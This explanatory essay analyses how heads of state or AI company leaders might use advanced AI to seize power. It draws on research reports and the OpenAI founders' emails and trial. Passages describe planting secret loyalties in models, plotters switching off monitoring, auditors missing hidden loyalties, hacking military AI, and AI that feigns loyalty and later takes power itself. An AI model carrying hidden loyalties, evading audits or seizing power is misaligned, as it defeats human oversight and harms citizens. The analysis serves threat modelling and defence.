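# Why companies and governments might use AI to seize power, and how the two threats interact

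## What it means to seize power with AI

To seize power is to gain control of a state, or the ability to override it, by escaping the legal and political checks on one's power. Generals have done this in a day with a small force and a radio station, and elected presidents have done it over years by filling courts and parliaments with loyalists. Both needed many people to go along with them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let a handful of people seize power with far less help. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify the people best placed to try as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable AI models of their time. An AI-enabled coup, the report's central term, is a seizure of power over a state in which AI systems do work that once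 required many human supporters.

### Neighbouring kinds of power

Seizing power means taking final authority away from the state, which market dominance and lobbying do not do. A company that dominates a market can dictate prices and terms to its customers, but a court can still fine it and a legislature can still break it up. Davidson and colleagues point out that US law even permits a monopoly as long as the company does nothing anti-competitive. Similarly, a lobbyist can press for a decision, but someone else makes it.

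Power concentration is a wider idea. It covers any process, lawful or not, that leaves important decisions to fewer people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. She adds that seizing power over one institution would not automatically lead to this, because no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all those decisions. So a country can suffer a seizure of power while the world as a whole stays fairly plural. Power can also become very concentrated without any identifiable grab, if wealth and information gradually end up in a few hands.

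Sources differ on how much harm follows from concentration of power alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats concentration in companies and concentration in states as distinct patterns with a similar result, which is less agency for individuals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded. It argues that concentration does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It is reasonable to require both explanations, but a seizure of power supplies the second almost by definition, because it consists of disabling the means of correction.

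People using AI to seize power is also different from AI seizing power for itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende, as a historical analogy for a sudden takeover by an AI system, though humans carried out every part of that coup. In an AI-enabled coup, humans would still give the orders. This makes the danger partly independent of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Davidson and colleagues reason that if alignment succeeds, a leader can align the systems to one person's wishes. If it fails and nobody notices, a leader might launch a coup with systems that later take power for themselves. Only a visible failure would deter plotters, because few people would stake their lives on an army they know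 to be unreliable.

### Military coups, executive coups and backsliding

The military coup is the best-documented way to take a state by force. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, using a dataset by Powell and Thyne (2011). Very few of them happened in mature democracies.

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so each wants to be on the winning side and decides by guessing what the others will do. Before the coup, everyone expects everyone else to defend the government, and that expectation sustains itself even in an army that dislikes the government.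 The plotters have to make soldiers expect the others to support the coup instead. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or they call the generals into one room, declare that all present have agreed, and wait for somebody to object. If nobody does, the generals take the silence as evidence of agreement. Two thirds of an army may prefer the old leader and still give way, because none of them knows that the rest feel the same.

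In an executive coup, someone who already governs lawfully removes the limits on their office, typically by packing the courts and legislature and changing the law to transfer powers to the executive. Democratic backsliding is the gradual erosion of those limits, and if nothing stops it, it ends in an executive coup. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but by 2020 was widely considered an authoritarian state. He also cites Hungary as a more recent case of checks disappearing one after another. Nobody can say exactly when such a process becomes a coup, and observers agree on the date only afterwards, if at all. Davidson reads the record as showing that mature democracies withstand military coups well but executive coups noticeably less well, even without AI.

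The academic definition of a coup fits the AI debate badly. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an open and unlawful attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader, and they count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Most scholars use this definition, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Because the target is always the incumbent, the definition excludes a president who dismantles the limits on the presidency. It also excludes the head of an AI company, who is not part of the state, although this restriction is contested. Powell and Thyne list several scholars who count only the armed forces as perpetrators and several others who include civilian groups and even mercenaries. The 200-odd coups are therefore mostly evidence about soldiers. They give no base rate for executive coups, and there are hardly any recorded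 cases of companies seizing power.

### Why rulers need other people

Rulers, including dictators, depend on cooperation. They need soldiers to carry the weapons, officials to apply the orders, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Davidson and colleagues treat this dependence as the main thing that spreads power through a society, and they collect examples of people who refused to cooperate. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair, and both the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. Employees who report what their company is doing are another check. People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a Ghanaian military government that met such broad dissatisfaction that it gave way to more democratic rule,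 because a country does not function when too many of its people stop cooperating.

The possibility of refusal constrains leaders even when nobody refuses. A leader who expects officials to balk does not give the order, or spends months on a justification that supporters can accept. Hadshar describes the same constraint on any large undertaking. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and whoever runs an organisation of that size has to persuade its members that what they are doing is good, or at least tolerable. She adds that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax.

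The concern about AI-enabled coups is that AI could end this dependence by doing the work people now do. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems with singular loyalty, which openly obey one person or small group above law and institutions. If such systems can replace soldiers, the leader no longer has to worry about whether soldiers would fire. Replacing ministry officials in the same way removes the people who might resign or leak. Once machines also run the economy, a general strike is no longer a threat, and a new ruler no longer needs even the allies who helped in the coup. Past dictators never reached that last stage because each had to keep at least some generals and police chiefs content.

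Much historical evidence supports the claim that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. AI would end that need only if it obeyed in cases where people would have refused, which depends on how it is trained. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has tried to make its AI refuse in such cases. Its *Claude's Constitution* is a model specification, a document in which a developer states how its AI models should behave and whom they should obey. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It is unclear whether such training would hold up against the people who control it.

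The replacement does not have to be complete. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an automated army would be enough for a coup if that tenth were loyal to the plotter and the rest responded to any constitutional crisis by doing nothing. This follows from Singh's account of how coups succeed. A machine built to stay out of politics would therefore be a poor defence, since most soldiers stay out of a successful coup.

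### The AI that the argument assumes

Davidson and colleagues say explicitly that none of this applies to the systems of April 2025, when they published. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion, cyber offence and the control of military systems. They also assume machines that do physical work, up to robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. AI has advanced quickly since then, but no current system has all these capabilities, and a coup without soldiers needs the physical ones as much as the intellectual ones. Some of the routes they describe also require governments and armies to have adopted such systems, which is a political decision and may come long after the technology exists.

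Their best-known figure concerns numbers. How large a workforce could one AI company run in 2030? The calculation goes as follows.

- The research group Epoch AI projects that the largest AI company will by then have computing power equal to 10⁸ H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI work. At 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for each chip, and with 40 per cent of that capacity in effective use, the total is 8 × 10²² operations per second, or roughly 10²³.
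- Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- If AI can do a person's work with as much computation as a brain uses, dividing the first number by the second gives between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each thinking at human speed.
- A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average US worker works about 1,800, so each copy supplies nearly five times a person's hours. That makes 5 million to 50 billion worker equivalents.

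Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which spans a factor of 10,000. Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end of the resulting range of AI copies more plausible. They think recent progress supports the lower figures for the brain, and they expect AI systems to become more efficient than brains once AI speeds up its own development. Using only the top of the range, 1 to 10 billion copies, gives 5 to 50 billion workers, while the full range starts at 5 million workers. The online edition of the report still gives the original figures.

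The calculation is also not a forecast. Its third step is an assumption about efficiency, and it supposes that every chip runs copies, leaving none for training new models. The authors think superior skill could raise the result by another factor of ten or more. Faster thinking would not raise it, because a fixed number of chips can run either many copies at human speed or fewer copies that think faster.

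According to the paper, such a workforce could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, cyber offence and strategy than the entire world does today. By the figure it cites, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development of all kinds. An AI workforce equivalent to 50 billion people would be 2,500 times that size, so the claim is safe at the top of the range. It is doubtful at the bottom, where a million copies would do the work of 5 million people, a quarter of the current total. But that is still more than three times Amazon's staff, and whoever controlled the compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run, would also control this workforce. For a seizure of power, the exact number matters less than whether the copies can do the jobs of soldiers, officials and engineers, which this arithmetic doesn't address.

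### Three test cases

A company that lawfully earned a tenth of its country's national income would concentrate power on a grand scale, but it would not have seized power. The government could still tax the company, regulate it or split it up, and the company would have to comply. In the largest economy, such a company would earn up to 2.5 per cent of the world's income, since by Hadshar's figures no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. No company currently earns as much as 1 per cent.

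If the company keeps growing, people may dispute whether it has seized power. Davidson and colleagues describe a firm that grows faster than the rest of the country until it controls most of the resources and becomes the de facto government, perhaps without doing anything illegal or illegitimate. They list this as a possible path to an AI-enabled coup but leave it out of their analysis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason why a modest lead might grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, two firms on the same curve keep the same ratio of size. If growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases in favor of the firm further along the curve. Earning money this way is not a seizure of power, and a reader who thinks that only illegal acts can amount to one will say that the company has seized nothing. But if the company can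 ignore a legislature's order to break it up, it has gained the ability to override the state, and how it became wealthy no longer settles whether it has seized power.

A president who uses AI surveillance that no law forbids is a harder case, and a disputed one. Governments often hold legal powers that they never fully use because they lack the staff. This shortage has been an unwritten safeguard, but Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to remove it. Democratic governments, too, have greatly increased their investment in AI surveillance, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The president has done nothing wrong by a strictly legal test, and Powell and Thyne's definition does not apply because the incumbent stays in office.

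If the test covers political checks as well as legal ones, whether AI surveillance counts as seizing power depends on whom it targets. A government that watches for fraud or terrorism, and that courts and voters can still overrule, has become more powerful without seizing power. If the same system follows judges, journalists and opposition candidates, and the president uses what it finds to prosecute them selectively or keep them quiet, the people who could have stopped the president are losing the means to do so. This is backsliding, even if every step is lawful, and it becomes an executive coup when no court, legislature or election can reverse the president's decisions. Because that point can be identified only in retrospect, people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether it has passed.

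The remaining case is an AI company's chief executive whose advice every minister follows, even though the ministers hold office lawfully, nobody threatens them, and any of them could refuse at any time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, describes a category close to this case, an unintentional seizure of power, which it contrasts with a deliberate AI-enabled coup. Such a seizure can result when governments come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. Hadshar illustrates how far this dependence could go with an invented scenario in which a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers of the council that governs American AI development. Apex's executives could take over the council openly but don't need to, because its systems draft most of the proposals, its models evaluate the options, and its security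 protocols determine what the other members see.

"Capture" is a better word than "seizure" for something that nobody intended. In a capture, an outside party controls an institution's decisions while the institution keeps its formal authority. Whether capture also amounts to a seizure depends on why the ministers agree. If the advice is good, and they can check it against a system that the executive does not control, the executive is acting as a very successful lobbyist. If they have no other source, or if the system has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the executive while it appears to serve them, then their consent depends on information supplied by the person who gains from it, and they have little basis for refusing. Some people will still insist that a minister who can refuse has lost nothing. The disagreement would matter in practice if the ministers wanted to change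 supplier and found that they could not run the government without the old one.

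## Why a leader might be tempted

An executive whose AI a whole government relies on has an opportunity to take power, even if they have never thought of doing so. That opportunity depends on what the AI can do, who controls it and who would notice its misuse. Whether the executive has a motive to use it depends on what they want and fear. Davidson and colleagues mostly study opportunity, but they suggest that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once they see a clear chance of doing so. If that is right, the good behaviour of today's leaders is little evidence of how they would act with advanced AI, because none of them has yet had the chance it would give.

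Leaders can also have ordinary reasons for creating the opportunity to seize power. Heads of state and company executives both want AI that follows their orders, because they want their policies carried out and their products built. Davidson and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Some of the engineers want extra ethical constraints on the system, but management refuses, arguing that these would harm productivity. Although nobody at the company wants a coup, the system would help with one, because it carries out any legal order, including an order to put a secret loyalty into the next model.

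### What leaders want and fear

Ambition is the obvious motive for both company heads and heads of state. Belief in their own good purposes may matter more, because it lets people who would be ashamed of plain ambition want power too. An executive who expects AI to cure cancer can come to think that every regulator causes deaths by delaying the cure, and a president who thinks the opposition will ruin the country can see an election as a danger to it. A leader whose purposes are good may still abandon them once nobody can object.

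A leader who would not otherwise seek more power may seize it for fear of losing control. They may be content with their present authority but unwilling to let it pass to someone they think is reckless. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the CEO has all three motives. He founded his company to cure diseases and fix the climate, he likes being in charge, and he expects the government to push him aside. Each motive gives him a reason to take over, so he never has to find out whether the better or worse ones are stronger.

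A company head has particular reason to fear the state, which can nationalise the company, regulate it out of business, or use its technology for politicians' own ends. The last fear best helps an executive justify seizing power, because doing so looks like a way to stop politicians from seizing it. The AI Futures Project cites the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as a precedent for being pushed aside. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

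Some founders have expected a government takeover without apparent alarm. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, emailed his fellow founder Elon Musk a three-stage plan. OpenAI would be a research non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, with question marks in place of a date. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with Musk. OpenAI had 55 employees when Brockman wrote it. By the time the case came to trial in 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion, and its leaders had far more to lose if it became a government project.

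A head of state has different worries from a founder, who can keep shares for life. The law limits a president's time in office, and leaving may mean losing immunity from prosecution and watching a successor undo the work. A president may also fear war, and one who expects an attack has a strong and often sincere case for forces that respond at once to a single commander. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which tension with a rival power grows and military officials hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do when his orders break the law. A president who believes that nobody else can win the war fears for both the country and his office, which makes the two motives hard to separate. Founders and heads of state may also worry that a rival will act first, which gives them a reason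 to pre-empt it.

### When an attempt would pay

A simple rule shows how these motives combine with opportunity. Let S be the value that a leader places on a successful seizure of power, F the value of a failed one and Q the value of leaving things as they are. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. It pays when this exceeds Q, which happens when

p > (Q − F)/(S − F).

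The threshold is the distance from failure to the status quo divided by the distance from failure to success. With S = 100, F = 0 and Q = 60, the leader needs a chance of success above 60 per cent. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real leader.

| What the leader faces | S | F | Q | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comfortable position | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
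| A position that is likely to be lost | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Severe punishment for failure | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| A first step that is easy to deny | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20% |

Fear lowers Q, the value of the status quo, because Q depends on what the leader expects to happen. Suppose a president values the present position at 60 but sees an even chance of losing it and ending up at 10. The status quo is then worth only 35, so a 35 per cent chance of success is enough, even though the president has become no more ambitious.

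A leader can prepare to seize power without committing to it, as in the last row of the table. Treating the choice as a single yes-or-no decision tends to hide this. The fictional executive has his company's AI made secretly loyal to him and puts off deciding whether to use it. He also thinks he could plausibly deny everything if something went wrong. Being caught at that stage is much less bad for him than being caught in a coup, so F is close to Q and even a low chance of success looks worth taking. Preparations should therefore be much more common than attempts, and some of the people who make them will sincerely believe they haven't decided anything.

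The chance of success depends heavily on how many people have to know about the plot. If each accomplice independently keeps the secret with probability 0.95, a plot with 50 accomplices stays secret with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. With 3 accomplices, it is about 0.86. The 60 per cent threshold therefore limits the size of a conspiracy. Even if everything else were certain to go well, the leader could have at most 9 accomplices, because with 10 the chance of success would be 59.9 per cent. A leader who needs only a 20 per cent chance could have up to 31.

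AI affects this calculation because it can replace the accomplices. Copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same choice, so their risks of exposing the secret are not independent. If the model keeps the secret with probability 0.95, the chance that all fifty copies keep it may be close to 0.95, compared with about 0.08 for fifty people who each decide independently with the same odds. This similarity is also a weakness for the leader, because a test that exposes one copy exposes all of them.

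The AI Futures Project asks whether a small group is more likely to seize power than one person, and leaves the question open. Recruiting colleagues gives a plotter more ways to act, and those who join are no longer potential whistleblowers. The calculation above omits that second advantage, since it counts accomplices only as a danger. But powerful AI makes allies less necessary, and the AI Futures Project thinks many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person whose helpers knew little of the overall plan.

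The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model for people too. Plotters recruit their friends, who are each safer than a random colleague, but friends also talk to each other, and one defection can set off the rest. The model doesn't account for how long the plot lasts, although a secret kept for a month may not last three years. It treats exposure as the end, which is wrong for an executive coup that is open and lawful for most of its course. It also leaves out conscience, except that a leader who would be ashamed to rule by force puts a low value on S. Because p is the leader's own estimate, an overconfident leader will attempt things that the true odds would have ruled out. People who have spent years being told they were wrong to take risks, and then winning, are likely to be overconfident.

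### The emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

The best documentary evidence about these motives in an AI company comes from OpenAI's early years. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from documents in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. The founders distrusted Google's laboratory DeepMind in particular. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* reports that Musk wrote that year that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

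By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for compute, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. The main obstacle was who would control it. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly immovable about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the equity. On 13 September Musk emailed Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board that would grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. He would appoint four of the 16, and he said a quarter of the influence was the least he would be comfortable with.

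On 20 September, Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman in an email to Musk and Altman titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work.) Musk had said that he did not want such control. But the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they expected him to keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, could create. They shared that fear, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Sutskever and Brockman wrote the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to describe Musk's worry,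 though Tom's Hardware attributes it to Musk himself.

Musk had evidently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. This is a small-scale version of the argument about refusal, made by two people who were deciding whether to rely on their own ability to refuse. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because their equity seemed good enough. They did not entirely trust Altman either. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI was connected to his political goals.

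Musk replied the same afternoon that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

The wording of the emails is more reliable than the story around them. OpenAI released the thread in December 2024 to support its side of the lawsuit, and chose what to publish alongside it. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) says that the other founders "refused to bow" to Musk's demands for control, but this is one party's account. Internal Tech Emails gives the same text from the court record, with small differences in the times of the replies, and the emails date from years before anyone sued.

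The founders gave their own explanations at the trial, which began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified that he had needed control to make sure the company went in the right direction, and that he was providing almost all the money, as Delouya and Gold (2026) report in *Musk testifies for a second day in a suit*. He also accused his co-founders of wanting as many shares as they could get. Sutskever gave a more commercial reason for Musk's behaviour, saying Musk felt his other businesses had suffered whenever he gave up some control.

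Altman testified that Musk at one point asked for 90 per cent of OpenAI's equity and would not promise in writing to give up long-term control (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk made 'hair-raising' demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, 2026). When the co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Altman said, Musk replied that he had not thought about it much but that control might pass to his children. According to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Altman had worked with many start-ups and had rarely seen leaders give up power over a successful one, so he doubted Musk's promise to step back.

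Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had a fixation with being chief executive, and Altman told the court that in 2017 he had also been thinking of running for governor of California. Former board members and executives testified that he had resisted the board's oversight. Japan Today's *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* reports that Brockman, one of the two men who had objected to Musk's control, held a stake worth $30 billion. In his 2017 diary, Brockman called the moment the only chance "to get out from Elon", according to Jacobs's *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance*. The people who warned against one man's control stood to gain from stopping him, though that does not make their warning wrong. Each camp accused the other of trying to control AGI, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

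The court never decided who was right. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk announced an appeal the next day, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). A ruling on the merits would not have established what anyone wanted to do with AGI, because the legal question was whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose.

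None of this is evidence that anybody planned to take over a state. It is normal to want a majority of a start-up one is paying for, and most founders who insist on it have ordinary reasons. The emails do support the narrower claim that the founders of a leading AI company took the danger of one-person control seriously when it had a few dozen employees, and saw that danger in each other as well as in their rivals. They also show how a good purpose and a wish for control can go together, since Musk said he needed to be in charge of the company so that it would go in the right direction.

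### Would most leaders want it?

A leader probably wouldn't be tempted to seize power. Running a large company or a country already gives them more power than most people would know how to use, and many leaders care about the law. AI Futures Project assumes a power-hungry chief executive and lets readers judge how dubious that assumption is.

A seizure of power needs only one willing leader. If one leader in twenty would act on a clear opportunity, and ten leaders independently got one, the chance that at least one of them would act is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The share of leaders who would act is probably higher than the share of ordinary people, because people reach the top of AI companies and governments by wanting it for years and beating others who also wanted it. But this selection for ambition doesn't show how much higher the share is. Wanting to win elections or build companies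 is different from being willing to overthrow a government, and voters, parties and boards also reject people who are too openly domineering, as OpenAI's founders rejected Musk's terms. Altman's remark about founders was informed, but he had an interest in the answer.

It is harder to dismiss the objection that leaders already live well, which means a high Q in the decision rule. Someone who mainly wants comfort, safety and a good name may value their present life at 60 and absolute power at no more than 70. With F at 0, that person needs at least an 86 per cent chance of success, and few plots against a functioning state have odds close to that. The objection is strongest for leaders whose wishes money can satisfy and much weaker for those with a project. By OpenAI's account, Musk said during the 2017 negotiation that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80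 billion for a city on Mars. A comfortable life does little to satisfy someone who wants to decide where humanity goes next. If such a person puts S at 1,000, with Q still at 60 and F at 0, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough.

The claim that clear opportunity creates intent answers both objections in a different way, without requiring a leader's character to change. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, hardly anyone asks whether they would want to rule. At 70 per cent, a leader with the same preferences may decide that they do, and then has every incentive to find good reasons for it. Davidson and colleagues offer this as a possibility and have no data for it. It would be difficult to test, because people who never get the chance never reveal what they would have done. Screening leaders for bad character is the sensible defence if intentions are fixed and rare, but if opportunity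 produces them, screening will pass people who have no such intent at the time and may form it later.

Self-interest can also weigh against an attempt when nobody knows who would succeed. Suppose ten leaders are equally likely to be the one who seizes power, and the other nine get F. With the numbers used above, each can expect 0.1 × 100, or 10, from a world in which somebody seizes power, and 60 from a world in which nobody can. Davidson and colleagues frame this argument with the veil of ignorance, the philosophical device of choosing rules without knowing one's own position, and conclude that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections today. The argument no longer works for a leader who becomes confident of winning.

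### AI that only seems loyal

A plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive who seizes power with a loyal AI looks basically identical from the outside to one whom the AI is using and will later turn on. The executive may need to be unreasonably confident in the AI's loyalty to go ahead, and the group suggests that the risk of betrayal could deter people.

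Under the decision rule, the risk of betrayal by the AI could be a strong deterrent. Suppose the AI is truly loyal with probability 0.8, and betrayal is as bad for the leader as a failed coup. The attempt then needs a 75 per cent chance of success, up from 60. If the probability of loyalty is only 0.6, the coup must be certain to succeed. Betrayal by a superhuman machine could well be worse than prison. If betrayal is valued at −100 and the probability of loyalty is 0.8, even a coup that is certain to succeed is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is what the leader already has.

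But this assumes that a leader who does nothing is safe from the AI. A disloyal system already running the company or ministry may take power whether or not anyone plots with it. If the danger is the same in both cases, staying put is worth only 0.8 × 60 = 48, the attempt is worthwhile when 80p exceeds 48, and the threshold returns to 60 per cent. The AI therefore deters a leader only through the extra risk that plotting creates. That risk may be large, since a plotter typically switches off monitoring and gives the AI access it would not otherwise have, but leaders who think they are doomed anyway will discount it.

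A plotter could try to reduce his doubts by testing the AI. AI Futures Project acknowledge a difficulty here in their own scenario, which assumes both that developers can give an AI the goals they intend and that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. Reliable checks would let the plotter be sure of the AI, but auditors with the same tools could then find the secret loyalty. Without such checks, the auditors may miss it, and the plotter can't be sure it is there. He has some advantages over the auditors, since he knows what he ordered and which data went into the training, and may have access that they lack, but unless he did the work himself, he knows these things mainly because an AI told him.

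## How a government could do it

A head of state who decides to seize power already has most of what coup plotters must capture. The army takes the government's orders, police and prosecutors can lawfully arrest people, and tax and border agencies hold records on nearly everyone. Most citizens also accept the government's right to rule. An elected president has this acceptance from the first day in office, while generals storm radio stations to create the appearance of it.

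Most governments lack the most capable AI models and the people who know how to build them. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the only developers ever to have led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, were three companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A government can buy access to their models, demand it on grounds of national security, or merge the private projects into one of its own. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

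Much of the work does not need the best models, though. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2, then about eighteen months old, to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about leaving their jobs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, points out that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download and run Llama. A government needs frontier AI mainly for tasks where it has to beat an opponent, such as breaking into well-defended computers or out-planning the opposition.

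### How AI comes to obey one person

Few legislatures would knowingly approve AI that is loyal only to a leader. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure against it, especially for systems in the army and the ministries. But they think a government could still end up with such AI through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

A government's seizure of power could start when an agency replaces officials or soldiers with AI because the AI is cheaper, or because a rival country is doing the same. The designers tell the system to follow both the law and the leader, who has legitimate authority, but they don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. Nobody notices the omission because the leader's instructions are usually lawful.

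Problems arise when orders conflict with the law. Suppose a president orders troops to close the parliament and attaches a memo from his lawyers arguing that an emergency permits it. The opposition calls the order illegal, and the supreme court has not yet ruled. An AI system that must obey the law would first have to decide what the law is, and it may have only the order and the memo to go on. A human officer has the same problem, but can call a colleague and knows that a later government may prosecute officers who guess wrong. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could use AI to write the legal justification and refine it until the army's AI systems accept it.

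Even if AI is trained to rank the law above the leader, somebody must still interpret the law. Davidson and colleagues consider training AI to defer to a committee or a court, but they warn against complete deference, because the committee could then stage a coup itself. People obey a supreme court only within limits. If its judges declared that they now held the president's powers too, the army would probably ignore them, but a completely deferential AI would obey. Training AI to follow the intentions of whoever drafted the rules gives the drafters too much power. An AI that relies on its own reading of the text may be misled by a loophole that no one foresaw. They leave the problem open and recommend testing huge numbers of edge cases before deployment.

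An emergency cuts that testing short. War is the clearest case, since an army that believes it is about to lose will accept machines it has barely checked, but a pandemic or a natural disaster can also give a leader reasons to hurry. Emergencies also bring extra legal powers. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States and observes that American courts usually defer when a president invokes national security, with some famous exceptions. He expects AI-driven attacks on power grids and banks to make the sense of emergency permanent. In his example, the monitoring introduced in response to a crisis continues after the crisis ends, which takes less than 48 hours.

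A government could do all of this openly. Davidson told AXRP that a president probably wouldn't bother with secret loyalties, which are technically difficult to insert, because he could argue publicly that the systems should obey him.

### Singular loyalty in the army

A president could make a respectable public case for military AI that simply obeys orders, since the president is commander-in-chief and no drone has ever checked whether an order was legal before carrying it out. Davidson and colleagues explain that this has been tolerable because a human operator is responsible for the legality of what military AI does, so engineers build it only to follow instructions. If the army removes the operator and keeps the obedient software, nobody is responsible. Davidson believes the framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army. But they did not have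 robots in mind, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army that obeys only the president.

A president with such an army might use it very little. In Davidson's account, he keeps up the appearance of legitimacy because it is useful, but begins to ignore the checks on his power. When a crowd gathers to protest, he orders the machines to clear it, an order human soldiers might have refused. Davidson expects the machines to force people home, probably without shooting everyone. Afterwards, everyone expects the next protest to end the same way, and the president can dismiss or jail, one at a time, officials who refuse to go along.

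Automation also makes the army easier to seize. If one company's AI designs most of the military's machines, those machines are likely to share flaws, and a group with far better hacking tools could disable some and command the rest. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who keeps the best cyber tools for himself and a few officials, uses them against his own army's robots when the legislature opposes him, and imposes martial law. They also describe a military coup that does not need robots, in which officers have come to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it, and it tells every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. The message would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but it would come from an adviser the officers trust.

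A head of state might need only a small automated force to seize power. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) examined what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and Matthews's findings suggest that capture is less likely when a presidential guard protects the leader. Robot guards loyal only to the leader would remove the risk of guards changing sides. Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could abuse procurement rules to build such a guard and later use it against the rest of the state.

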